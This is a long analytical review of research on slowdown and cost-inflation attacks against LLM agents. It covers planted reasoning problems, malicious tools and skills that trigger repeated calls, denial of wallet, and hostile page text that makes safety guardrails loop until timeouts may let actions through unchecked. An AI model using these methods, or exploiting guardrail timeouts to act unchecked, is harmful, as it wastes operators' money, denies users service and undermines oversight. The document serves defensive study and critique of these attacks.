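The underlying idea is older than language models. Many programs handle typical input quickly but slow down sharply on a few unusual inputs of the same size. One example is a hash table, a common structure for storing records. A formula assigns each record to a slot, and the program usually checks only one or two records to find the right one. If 10,000 records all land in the same slot, the program must compare each new record with all those already there, so filling the table takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000. In 2003 Crosby and Wallach described how attackers could exploit such worst cases, and called these algorithmic complexity attacks. A small amount of well-chosen input is enough, so the attacker doesn't have to flood the system with traffic.

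Shumailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2021 with sponge examples, inputs chosen to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. A translation model, for instance, does more work on a sentence that splits into many tokens or produces a long translation than on another sentence with the same number of letters. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OVERTHINK*, point out that such attacks did not keep the output correct. A user who receives nonsense after a long wait is likely to suspect a fault.

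### A hard problem in a source the model reads

Kumar and colleagues set out to slow down reasoning models while keeping their answers correct. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps but often hide them, so a user who gets a correct answer can't see that the model wrote ten times as much as usual.

The attacker places a hard problem in a source that the model will read, together with text that leads the model to work on the problem without discussing it in its answer. The problem has nothing to do with the user's question. In the coffee-filter example, the user asks which filter fits the machine, the model works through the planted problem, and then it names the right filter. If R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes about question q with source z, the attacker wants an altered source z* such that

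R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z), while the answer stays about the same.

How hard a problem looks to a person is a poor guide to how many reasoning tokens a model will use on it. Three models averaged 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and more than twice as many on a much easier kind of task.

In their largest test, the researchers inserted one general-purpose text into the sources for three question sets and gave the questions and altered sources to nine models. FreshQA pairs questions with Wikipedia articles, SQuAD pairs them with short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR uses invented stories, such as murder mysteries, that require several steps of deduction. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens five of the models used without and with the attack.

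| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |

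OpenAI's o1 wrote almost the same amount under attack in all three columns. Its ratio is 46 on SQuAD and 6 on the murder mysteries mainly because it normally writes little about a SQuAD question. The planted problem added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in each column, or a little over a minute at 100 tokens a second.

Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points, up or down. The largest drop was for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries, from 80% to 66%. With about 50 stories, that is a difference of seven answers, which could partly be chance.

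The paper gives two peak increases in reasoning tokens for FreshQA. The 13× in its abstract comes from o1 and Gemini 2.5 in the nine-model test. The 27× in its conclusion comes from a smaller test in which the researchers tailored the hostile text to the article it appeared in, and GPT-5 wrote 15,500 reasoning tokens. The unrounded ratio, 27.7×, assumes a baseline of 560 tokens without the hostile text, but the table with the result lists 640, which would make it 24×. The tailored text was also slightly easier to notice, since GPT-5's score for keeping its answers to the user's question fell from 100% to 90%.

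Kumar and colleagues also tested three coding agents on small programming jobs, such as writing a card game. They put the hostile text in either the project's README file (its introductory notes), its code, or a skill file, which contains instructions for a particular kind of task. The text in skill files affected each agent's reasoning most.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal → attacked skill file | Output tokens, normal → attacked skill file |
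|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 → 389 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 → 10,545 |

The highest average in the results is 12.7×, which is also the figure in the paper's conclusion. The abstract's figure of 17× for coding agents does not match any of the averages. A single OpenCode run reached 45×.

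The researchers' conclusion that Claude Code is more robust holds for its reasoning tokens, but its output grew by about 8,000 tokens because it wrote extra program files to solve the planted problem. Counting only reasoning tokens misses most of the additional work in both Claude Code and Codex. All the finished programs passed their tests, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

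### Tool responses that prompt further calls

A planted problem can lengthen one response only up to the model's output cap of M tokens. But an agent produces many responses, and each tool result can trigger another, so an attack that keeps the agent going for n turns can make it generate up to nM tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker runs a tool server that the agent already has a reason to call. If the coffee-filter agent asks such a tool for the delivery date, the server requests another call with a long input, then another, and returns the date only at the end. To the agent, this looks like an ordinary procedure with several steps, and the user still gets a correct date.

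The researchers tested six models on 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks. Average output rose to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request, while the agents still completed 76% to 96% of the tasks, compared with 84% to 100% normally. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, 658×, generating 57,255 tokens instead of 87. Seed-32B generated more tokens under attack, 90,298, but its increase was only 95× because it normally generated 950. The abstract describes the 658× as an increase in "per-query cost", but it is a ratio of output tokens and excludes input tokens.

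The attack also cut the speed of harmless tasks running at the same time on the same machines by about half, while OverThink's planted problems barely changed it in most cases. These tests used an emulator with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. A real agent has other tools available, which affects the outcome.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar multi-step procedure in a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend by installing skills. The attacker publishes a malicious skill and waits for someone to install it. At the strongest of three settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's input rose from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens (16.4×). Input rose 2.9× for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 5.1× for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude never returned the expected result, so its user would have paid for a failed task.

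DeepSeek soon wrote a short script to produce the long inputs the skill demanded, and Gemini did the same after writing some of them out itself. Gemini's output therefore never exceeded 1,273 tokens, and most of the token use came from repeatedly reading the growing session record. These ratios are approximate because they compare the attack with a typical request rather than with the same task. In one matched pair of Gemini runs, the attack increased token use 8.9-fold and added 56 seconds.

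In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a paying customer of a business software company that offers an agent. The customer supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether a background process has finished, and a request that makes the agent wait until it has. Neither looks suspicious alone. If the process keeps receiving new work, the agent may keep checking long after completing the actual task. Across five collections of office tasks and four models, the number of calls rose by a factor of 10.3 on average (geometric mean). The largest increase was 93.9×, when Claude Sonnet 5 made about 2,700 calls instead of 29.

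Many of these runs ended only because they reached the researchers' limit. In one task, Qwen3.8-27B went from 5 calls to 200, the cap on its turns. The researchers selected the tasks and simulated the background updates. In the main comparison, the same tool and request added only a few calls when the background process had already finished.

The four studies differ most in what the attacker has to control.

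| Study | What the attacker must control | Highest average or median ratio | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Text in a source the agent reads | 46× reasoning tokens | Question sets with altered sources |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | A tool server | 658× output tokens | Emulator |
| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | 16.4× input tokens | Full OpenClaw installation |
| Yu and colleagues | A tool and the user's request | 93.9× requests to services | Benchmarks with simulated updates |

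The first attack is the only one that needs just a web page, and the researchers tested it by inserting the text into prepared sources, not by publishing a page and waiting for an agent to find it. The other three require someone to connect a tool or install a skill, which gives the agent's operator a chance to refuse. Yu and colleagues describe two further attacks, LoopTrap and OTORA, as working through retrieved content, so a page may also be enough to cause extra calls. However, their tests delivered LoopTrap through a tool, where it multiplied calls 2- to 10-fold.

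### Newer models and real deployments

Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable. They cite the number of reasoning tokens written under attack: GPT-5 wrote 3,600 and the older o3-mini 2,180, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 and Claude 3.7 only 1,710. But the still older o1 wrote 7,150, about twice as many as GPT-5, so the comparison depends on which older model is chosen. They also give no token count for Fable 5 without the attack, and a model that reasons at greater length about every question would write more under attack too. The results show that the attack still adds work for a recent model, but not that newer models are more vulnerable.

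Lower reasoning settings reduce the number of reasoning tokens a model uses under attack, but hardly change the factor by which the attack increases them. The attack raised o1's reasoning tokens from 350 to 4,940 at its low setting, a factor of about 14, and from 810 to 10,180 at its high setting, a factor of about 13. An operator who chooses the low setting therefore halves the wait under attack.

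For attacks through tools, comparing the emulator with OpenClaw is more informative than comparing models by age. Output-token ratios ranged from 66× to 658× in the emulator and from 2× to 16× in OpenClaw. Some of this gap may reflect how much work each attack required. The rest is probably because the agents in OpenClaw could run scripts and their ordinary requests already involved more output than the shortest ones in the emulator. Their ordinary input was also large, between 13,000 and 61,000 tokens, because a working agent needs long instructions and tool descriptions, which kept the input ratios down.

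More capable models don't seem to be consistently more or less vulnerable. In the office tasks of Yu and colleagues, Sonnet 5 had the lowest average ratio of the four models (4.1×, compared with 19.3× for Qwen3.8-27B), but on a different benchmark it had the study's highest ratio. The single- and double-digit figures from OverThink and OpenClaw are probably the most relevant to a commercial agent that reads ordinary web pages. The 658× figure is better read as a measure of what a malicious tool can do to an agent with few alternatives.

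### Who pays

The company that runs the agent, rather than the user, often pays for the extra tokens. Kumar and colleagues point out that this happens with free services and flat subscriptions, where the user's price stays the same. The company may in turn buy tokens from a model provider at a metered price. Yu and colleagues built their attack around this arrangement, in which a business software company collects a fixed fee from its customer and pays its supplier for every call the agent makes.

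These attacks can also harm subscribers, because many plans limit usage. Dong and colleagues warn that an attack can exhaust the quota before the agent finishes its task. The user then has no quota left, and the purchase isn't completed.

Under metered access, the customer whose account the agent uses pays directly. Security researchers call an attack on this bill denial of wallet, a term that originated in cloud computing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied why such an attack can go on costing money after a tool has returned its result. The agent's software usually keeps the result in the conversation so that the model can refer to it. The model then reads it again at every later step, and the provider charges for it each time. With an initial prompt of P tokens and tool results of T tokens each, the total input over N model calls is

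N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

Suppose the coffee-filter agent makes 12 calls with an initial prompt of 2,000 tokens. If each tool result has 500 tokens, the model reads 57,000 tokens, which costs 5.7 cents at $1 per million tokens. If a malicious tool pads each result to 5,000 tokens, the same 12 calls use 354,000 tokens and cost 35 cents. If the tool also prompts further calls, the number of tokens from rereading earlier results grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The same arithmetic applies to a long web page that stays in the conversation, although Zhang and colleagues tested only malicious tools that the agent already had permission to use.

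In the paper's experiments, the most expensive of 69 attacked sessions with a known price cost $3.40, and the median was about 72 cents. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents. The paper's headline figure of 14,293× is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, so it doesn't compare attacked sessions with harmless ones. By that measure, even the harmless coffee-filter session above would score 28.5×. The models tested were mostly older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

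To isolate the effect of keeping old results, Zhang and colleagues reran a set of tasks with the results kept in full, shortened or deleted. Keeping them in full raised the average cost by 21% to 36%. This increase was small compared with that in the attacked sessions, where the tools also returned padded results and prompted extra calls. Providers also often charge less for input that they have recently processed, which reduces the added cost. Such input made up about 90% of the total in the strongest attack on Gemini in OpenClaw. Dong and colleagues estimated that this attack raised the price of the request from 2 cents to 29 cents, but they used the full list price, so the real bill would have been lower.

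Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so its 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack cost only about 20 cents per visit. A thousand visits would cost the agents' operators around $195 in total. The attacker would get none of that money, so the motive would have to be something else, such as harming a competitor or disrupting a service. An operator can cap the loss with a token or spending budget, but if the budget runs out before the agent reaches the checkout, the user doesn't get the filter.

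## How hostile pages slow the guardrail

The attacks in the previous section slow the agent itself. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues described a way to slow the guardrail, which should be harder to distract because its instructions are to judge a single action, not to help with whatever it reads. If text on a page resembles a reasoning guardrail's assessment procedure, the guardrail can treat that text as part of the procedure and carry out a far longer assessment than its operator asked for.

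Almost everything known about this attack comes from one group's measurements. Their study is a preprint, and no independent replication or reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. Gu and colleagues repeat its headline figures in their survey but did not rerun the experiments. Zhang and colleagues list it among their references, and *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how agents recover from failed tools, cites it in passing.

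### Why a puzzle fails where a procedure works

If a review of the coffee filter contains a hard logic puzzle, a model that answers questions about the page may start solving it, as in the OverThink experiments. The guardrail, however, has to decide whether putting this filter in the basket matches the user's request, so it can dismiss the puzzle as irrelevant in a sentence. Zhou and colleagues use the term "task confinement" for the way a guardrail's instructions, and sometimes its training, keep it focused on evaluating the proposed action.

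Now suppose that the review contains text laid out like a safety assessment. The guardrail's operator has typically already instructed it to consider the possible risks, weigh the evidence and give a verdict, so the hostile text adds to a task the model is already doing. To ignore the addition, the model has to distinguish the operator's instructions from those in a stranger's review, although both arrive as text in the same input. This may make the hostile text harder to ignore than an unrelated task, such as a crossword.

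The weakness is hard to separate from what makes these guardrails useful. Operators want a model that works through its procedure thoroughly before reaching a verdict, and the attack exploits that thoroughness.

Text that merely resembles an assessment has a modest effect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku acted as the guardrail, a minimal text in the form of an assessment made it write 5,084 characters, about 2.6 times as much as on harmless input. It wrote 2,195 characters, hardly more than normal, in response to text not yet tuned against a guardrail, and 59,182 in response to fully tuned text. An ordinary shop page with a safety checklist is therefore unlikely to cause a long delay by accident.

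### Eight models in the guardrail's role

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues prepared hostile text using TS-Guard-8B, an open model trained specifically as a guardrail for agents. They then gave the text to TS-Guard and to seven general-purpose models that had received a guardrail's instructions. Each model judged actions from three benchmarks: AgentDojo and ASB, which appeared earlier, and AgentHarm, whose tasks are openly harmful, such as writing malware.

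The researchers prepared the text in two ways, and the table shows the results for the one that usually had the larger effect. Each ratio compares the length of the written analysis under attack with its length on a harmless input of similar size. "Loop" means the model repeated itself more than ten times.

| Model | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentHarm | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2× | 63.4× | 43.8× | AgentDojo, ASB |
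| TS-Guard-8B | 45.2× | 49.6× | 46.5× | all three |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.7× | 26.3× | 23.6× | all three |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.2× | 33.8× | 21.1× | ASB |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.0× | 21.0× | 21.2× | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1× | 26.3× | 23.0× | all three |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.1× | 23.9× | 19.1× | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6× | 21.8× | 17.4× | none |

The other way of preparing the text gave ratios between 13.2× and 50.2×, the lowest of which sets the lower end of the study's range of 13× to 63×. The upper end is not typical, since half of the ratios in the table are below 24× and every ratio above 34× belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2 or TS-Guard. The researchers prepared the text on TS-Guard, so it transferred to seven other models, not the eight given in the abstract. That is still a strong result, since each of the seven comes from a different developer and the text needed no changes.

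In half of the 24 combinations, the model looped. Zhou and colleagues expect a loop to continue until something outside the model stops it, so those output lengths depend on the output cap as well as the text. GLM-4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini never looped by this definition but still wrote about 17 to 24 times as much as normal. An operator who stops repetition would not have caught those cases.

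The wait these ratios imply for a user varies widely by model. At 100 tokens a second and roughly four characters per token, the average for English text, a check by GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo would take 35 seconds instead of just under two. Claude 3.5 Haiku would need about two and a half minutes instead of six seconds, and Qwen3.5-9B about 20 minutes instead of 52 seconds. Few products would use a guardrail that takes 52 seconds per action on harmless pages, so Qwen's output under attack is weak evidence of what a real user would experience. The GPT-4o-mini figures are closer to what a plausible product would produce, and a dozen such checks would add about seven minutes to the purchase of the filter.

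An attacker usually doesn't know how a guardrail's instructions are worded. To see how much this matters, the researchers took text prepared for one set of guardrail instructions, ToolSafe, and tried it with two others, TaskShield and MELON, on three of the models. The analyses were 13% to 18% shorter under TaskShield than under ToolSafe, and up to 5% longer under MELON, but all were still more than 20 times as long as normal. The text evidently exploits something the three sets of instructions share, not the wording of any one of them. One of the nine lengths needs checking, because the paper gives 53,074 characters both for Claude 3.5 Haiku under TaskShield and as the result of a different experiment. Even if that figure is a copying error, the other results support the same conclusion.

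The text can be short. In one illustrated case it had about 800 characters, the length of a fairly long customer review, and the resulting analysis ran to more than 50,000 characters.

None of the eight is a commercial agent's guardrail. Zhou and colleagues could not see the output of such guardrails, and Claude Code and Codex each have rules that determine which actions the guardrail reviews and what it reads. Both products also use newer models than GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024.

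### Six earlier attacks on the same guardrail

The claim that guardrails resist unrelated work rests on a comparison with six earlier methods for making language models write too much. These include OverThink, *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which targets large reasoning models, and *ThinkTrap*, which targets commercial models that the attacker can use but not inspect. They also include Engorgio and Crabs, which try to make ordinary language models produce very long answers. For each method, the researchers prepared several texts, inserted them into the same agent records, and reported the longest analysis that resulted. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the guardrail throughout.

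The middle column below shows what the methods achieved on the systems they were designed for, as reported by Gu and colleagues.

| Method | Effect on its intended target | Effect on the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | 6–7× as many tokens as ordinary queries | 1.20× |
| OverThink | up to 46× additional reasoning | 1.15× |
| Crabs | over 250× response time | 1.14× |
| Engorgio | 1.5–2.5× output length on models other than the one attacked directly | 1.11× |
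| ThinkTrap | 50–100× as many tokens | 1.11× |

The sixth method, RECUR, reached 1.16×. Zhou and colleagues consider all six results to be within the normal variation of the guardrail's output. Their own text reached 27.7×.

As noted earlier, the lengths printed with that comparison imply about 31×, not 27.7×. The earlier methods are measured against a baseline of 1,984 characters, whereas 27.7× implies one of about 2,240. Against the longer baseline, the six earlier methods would range from 0.99× to 1.06×, which is almost no effect. The new attack has a far larger effect than the earlier ones on either baseline.

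It is less clear that the guardrail's instructions explain the gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku lacks the separate reasoning stage that OverThink and ReasoningBomb were built to exploit, so those methods might have failed even if the model had been answering questions about the page. Testing the same texts on the same model without the guardrail's instructions would separate the two explanations. A newer reasoning model would also be a fairer target as the guardrail. For Engorgio, the drop is small in any case, because text its developers prepared on one model had only a modest effect on related ones.

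The comparisons with RECUR and ThinkTrap are also weaker than the others, because the code for both was not public and Zhou and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it. They describe ThinkTrap's texts as tied to one model and unable to transfer to models whose internals are hidden, but its developers designed it for such models. The reconstruction may have missed whatever makes it work on those models.

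Still, this table isn't the only evidence for the task confinement explanation. The new text had its effect across different models, benchmarks and guardrail instructions, which would be surprising if the effect came from a quirk of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main question the table leaves open is how well a guardrail built on a current reasoning model would resist a puzzle.

### Two signs inside the model

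Zhou and colleagues also looked for traces of the loop in the model's internal calculations, including its attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In looping cases, the average weight on the headings in the model's own analysis was 9.6 times as high as in normal cases. They describe a cycle in which the model writes a heading, attends to it, continues the pattern it set, and so produces more headings to attend to. If this is right, the hostile text only has to start the loop, and the model's own output keeps it going.

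The other trace is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If it assigns probability pᵢ to each possible token i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The guardrail's output had an average entropy of 0.264 bits per token in normal analyses and 0.132 in looping ones. For comparison, a fair choice between two tokens has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If the model had only two options each time, these averages would correspond to probabilities of about 95.5% and 98.2% for the likelier token. So the guardrail's normal output is already very predictable, and its uncertainty halves in a loop.

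The researchers conclude that the model has stopped reasoning and is mechanically filling in a form. The measurements are consistent with that, but low entropy is weak evidence for the cause, because repetitive text becomes easier to predict whatever started the repetition. The higher attention to headings is more informative, though a looping analysis may also draw more attention to headings simply because it contains more of them. Showing that this attention sustains the loop would require reducing it artificially and checking whether the model stops looping. Both signs can be measured only with access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the three closed models.

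Similar loops occur outside guardrails. Gu and colleagues describe LoopLLM, an attack that makes ordinary language models produce repetitive, low-entropy output. Its outputs reached more than 90% of the permitted length, compared with about 20% for methods that only try to delay the end of an answer. The guardrail result is more plausible because these loops are a known weakness of language models. Zhou and colleagues add a way to start one in a model that ignores unrelated requests.

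### More capable guardrails

Zhou and colleagues argue against operators buying a better guardrail as a solution. They write that models with stronger reasoning produce longer loops, because such models follow the structure in the hostile text more closely. If so, the problem would grow with every new generation of models.

The paper's own results don't show such a trend. For the web-shop test, the researchers prepared a separate text on Qwen3.5-9B and tried it on three models.

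| Model | Delay, web test | Tokens, web test | Written analysis, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6× | 39.3× | 17.4–21.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.89× | 4.48× | not among the eight |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.83× | 2.69× | 23.0–26.3× |

GPT-4o-mini slowed down four times as much as DeepSeek-R1, even though only DeepSeek-R1 is built for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that obedience to instructions matters more than depth of reasoning. That fits their explanation of the attack but is hard to reconcile with the claim that stronger reasoning makes the slowdown worse. The two could both be true if the models that reason best were also the most obedient, but the study doesn't measure either quality separately.

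The ranking of the models isn't stable either. Qwen3.5-9B was the least affected in the web test, even though the researchers had prepared the text on it, but in the main experiment its ratios were slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The two tests used different guardrail instructions, surrounding content and text, and these differences evidently matter at least as much as the choice of model.

Part of the contrast in the web test may come from how much each model normally writes. A guardrail that already writes a lot can look robust because the same amount of extra text is a smaller multiple of its usual output. On harmless inputs in the main experiment, Qwen wrote about 20,000 characters and GPT-4o-mini about 800. If they had written the same amounts in the web shop, Qwen's 2.69× would have added about 34,000 characters and GPT-4o-mini's 39.3× about 31,000. The hostile text would then have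 caused nearly the same extra work in both models, as the planted problems did in OpenAI's o1 across different question sets.

The main experiment doesn't support the claim any more clearly. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two smallest models whose size is known, produced the longest analysis. Gemini 3 Flash is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, but its ratios are only slightly higher. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model, had the highest ratio, followed by TS-Guard, which has eight billion parameters.

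Some evidence suggests, however, that larger models may be better at recognising which text comes from a stranger, as a guardrail would need to do here. In the survey of embedded instructions on live websites, small models followed the instructions in plain text about twice as often as the 13 models did on average. The comparison is loose because those instructions were open commands, not imitations of a safety procedure.

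A proper test would compare several sizes or generations of one model family, using the same hostile text, instructions and output cap, and would report the added tokens as well as the ratio. Until someone runs that test, neither the pessimistic claim nor the hope that a newer model will solve the problem has much evidence to support it.

### Guardrails that write little

The amount a guardrail has learned to write seems to predict its exposure to slowdowns better than its capability does. The evidence comes from the study's desktop test, in which an agent operated a computer with an email program, a browser and a terminal. Its guardrail was ShieldAgent, a small Qwen2.5 model trained to give a brief analysis and then answer "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldAgent runs three checks on every action: whether the action refers to something real on the screen, whether it complies with the safety policy,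 and whether the resulting state would be safe.

On harmless content, the three checks together produced 504 tokens in 12.4 seconds. Under attack, they produced 9,284 tokens in 178.6 seconds, which is 18.42 times the tokens and 14.4 times the delay. At that rate, the checks for a task of 8 to 12 actions would take 24 to 36 minutes. The paper's introduction gives 18× as the increase in latency, but that figure is the increase in tokens.

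To cause this slowdown, Zhou and colleagues had to both use hostile text and make the software that ran the model continue past the point where it would have stopped. A model normally ends its output by producing a special stop token, and ShieldAgent had learned to do so after about 170 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this training makes the model resistant to text-based attacks. The hostile text led the model to fill the extra output with more safety analysis instead of meaningless repetition.

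A web page cannot force generation this way, because under the study's own threat model the attacker cannot change the operator's guardrail settings. The 18.42× ratio therefore applies to an attacker who already has some control over the operator's software and could probably do worse things than slow down a check. Two of the three checks stopped only when they reached the 4,096-token cap, so the ratio also depends on the choice of cap. Measuring how much the hostile text contributed would require running the same forced generation on a harmless page.

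Zhou and colleagues also say the three checks triple the attack's effect. This is true of the absolute number of tokens but not of the ratio to the harmless baseline, because that baseline of 504 tokens already includes all three checks.

In the desktop test, training a guardrail to be brief apparently protected it from the attack. ShieldAgent, which was trained this way, is similar in size to TS-Guard, and both were trained as guardrails. But TS-Guard had learned to write out its reasoning, and its analyses grew by a factor of 40 to 50, so safety training alone did not protect it. The evidence that brevity helps comes from one model and from the researchers' description, as they give no separate token count for hostile text without forced generation.

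Shortening the guardrail's output isn't worthwhile if it makes the guardrail much less accurate, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it can. The company's single-token filter blocked far more harmless actions on its own than when written reasoning followed it. Several research groups are trying to keep the benefit of reasoning without the text. In latent reasoning, the model carries out intermediate steps as internal numerical states without turning them into words.

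Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a latent guardrail, which reasons without writing out its steps, in stages from one that reasons in writing. Across ten tests, it matched the written version's F1 score while using 22.4 times fewer tokens and running 12.9 times as fast. It also beat Llama Guard 3, a classifier without reasoning, by 8.24 points. In *RealGuard* (2026), a latent guardrail took 57 milliseconds per check, compared with 792 for a written-reasoning guardrail of the same size, and its F1 score for judging users' requests was higher, at 82.82 compared with 80.98. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a third latent guardrail, which scored higher than its written-reasoning teacher model in six of nine settings.

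If a guardrail doesn't write out an analysis, a page can't slow it down by making that analysis longer, although a long page still takes time to read. However, these scores come from judging chat requests and responses, most of which are short and self-contained. An agent's guardrail has to compare a proposed payment with the user's request and with everything the agent has read since, and written reasoning might still be worth the extra time for such comparisons.

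## What happens when a safety check runs out of time

An operator who doesn't want users to wait many minutes for a verdict will stop long checks at some limit, such as 30 seconds. When a check reaches the limit, the guardrail hasn't returned "allow" or "block", but the surrounding software still has to handle the proposed action. Under a fail-open rule, the action goes ahead, so an agent buying a coffee filter would pay for it without a completed check. Under a fail-closed rule, the software blocks the payment.

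### From firewalls to guardrails

Network engineers used the terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" for firewalls, which control the traffic entering a network, long before anyone applied them to AI agents. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explains that a fail-open firewall leaves the network reachable but unprotected when it crashes, so an attacker who can crash it can bypass it. A good firewall is fail-closed, so it cuts the network off when it crashes. The paper is mainly about intrusion detectors, which watch copies of the traffic and raise an alarm. These are always fail-open, because the traffic keeps flowing when they stop working.

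Two studies overloaded network intrusion detectors with very little traffic. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, sent the Bro detector carefully chosen packets at less than a dial-up modem's bandwidth. After six minutes it was dropping up to 71% of its traffic. Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, kept the Snort detector permanently overloaded with one packet every three seconds, while hundreds of intrusions passed unnoticed. They point out that a prevention system, which traffic has to pass through, would lose packets instead. Content has to pass through an agent's guardrail too, so its operator can choose whether an overloaded guardrail lets attacks through or blocks content.

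Smith and colleagues changed Snort's algorithm to remember which partial matches had already failed, rather than abort long inspections and leave gaps in detection. Hostile packets then took at most about ten times as long to inspect as normal ones, and Snort caught every intrusion in their live test. The new algorithm gives the same answers with less work, so there is rarely a need to choose between fail-open and fail-closed. Nobody knows how to shorten a guardrail's written analysis while similarly guaranteeing the same verdict.

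The classic argument for failing closed is older still. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for protecting stored data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that someone wrongly refused access will complain, so the fault soon comes to light, whereas a wrongly granted permission may go unnoticed for years.

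The same difference applies to timeouts. If a timeout blocks an order, the user will notice that the filter hasn't arrived, but an order that went through without a finished check looks like any other. Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal "a safe situation", but that is less true when an attacker causes the refusals on purpose and can repeat them.

Some recent guardrails follow the principle closely. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which looks for confidential data in prompts to coding agents, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns unreadable output or can't be reached. The stated reason is that a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

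A system can also have a fallback rule that nobody deliberately chose. In Zhou and colleagues' desktop test, cutting off the guardrail's output removed the final answer, and the program reading the output treated a missing answer as "unsafe". A program that searched only for the word "unsafe" would have treated the same output as approval. Such details are easy to get wrong. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. In 82% of these places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met all the requirements the researchers derived for them. The requirements cover much more than missing verdicts, so the figures don't show how many systems fail open.

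### Ten tasks in a web shop

Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules. They built a shop with ten pages and gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini ten tasks from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. The tasks included searching for a product, filling the basket and checking out. A guardrail called WebGuard rated each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk. The agent attempted the same tasks on a clean site and, under three timeout settings, on a site with hostile text.

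| Condition | Tasks completed | Seconds per check | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.28 | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout set | 4 of 10 | 35.28 | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 | 5,644 | 34 |

The attack clearly caused a delay, but much of the extra work came from one task. In the attack without a timeout, the checkout task used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for all ten tasks. The other nine averaged about 16,000 tokens, roughly 20 times the normal figure, compared with 39 times when all ten are included.

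The 15 checks in the checkout task averaged 87 seconds. At the reported ratio of 131×, the checks for the whole task would normally take about ten seconds in total, or eight steps at the usual speed. So each check took about 68 times as long as an average one on the clean site, and the agent apparently needed almost twice as many steps. A typical check would still have far exceeded a 30-second limit.

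Retries could explain why the average in the blocking condition, 57.51 seconds, exceeds the 30-second limit, though the paper doesn't mention any. The agent proposed 55 actions in that condition, and the checks on 34 of them timed out. If the software made three attempts at each of those 34 checks and the others ran at normal speed, the average would be about 56 seconds. Many programs repeat failed requests automatically, so a researcher could easily overlook the retries.

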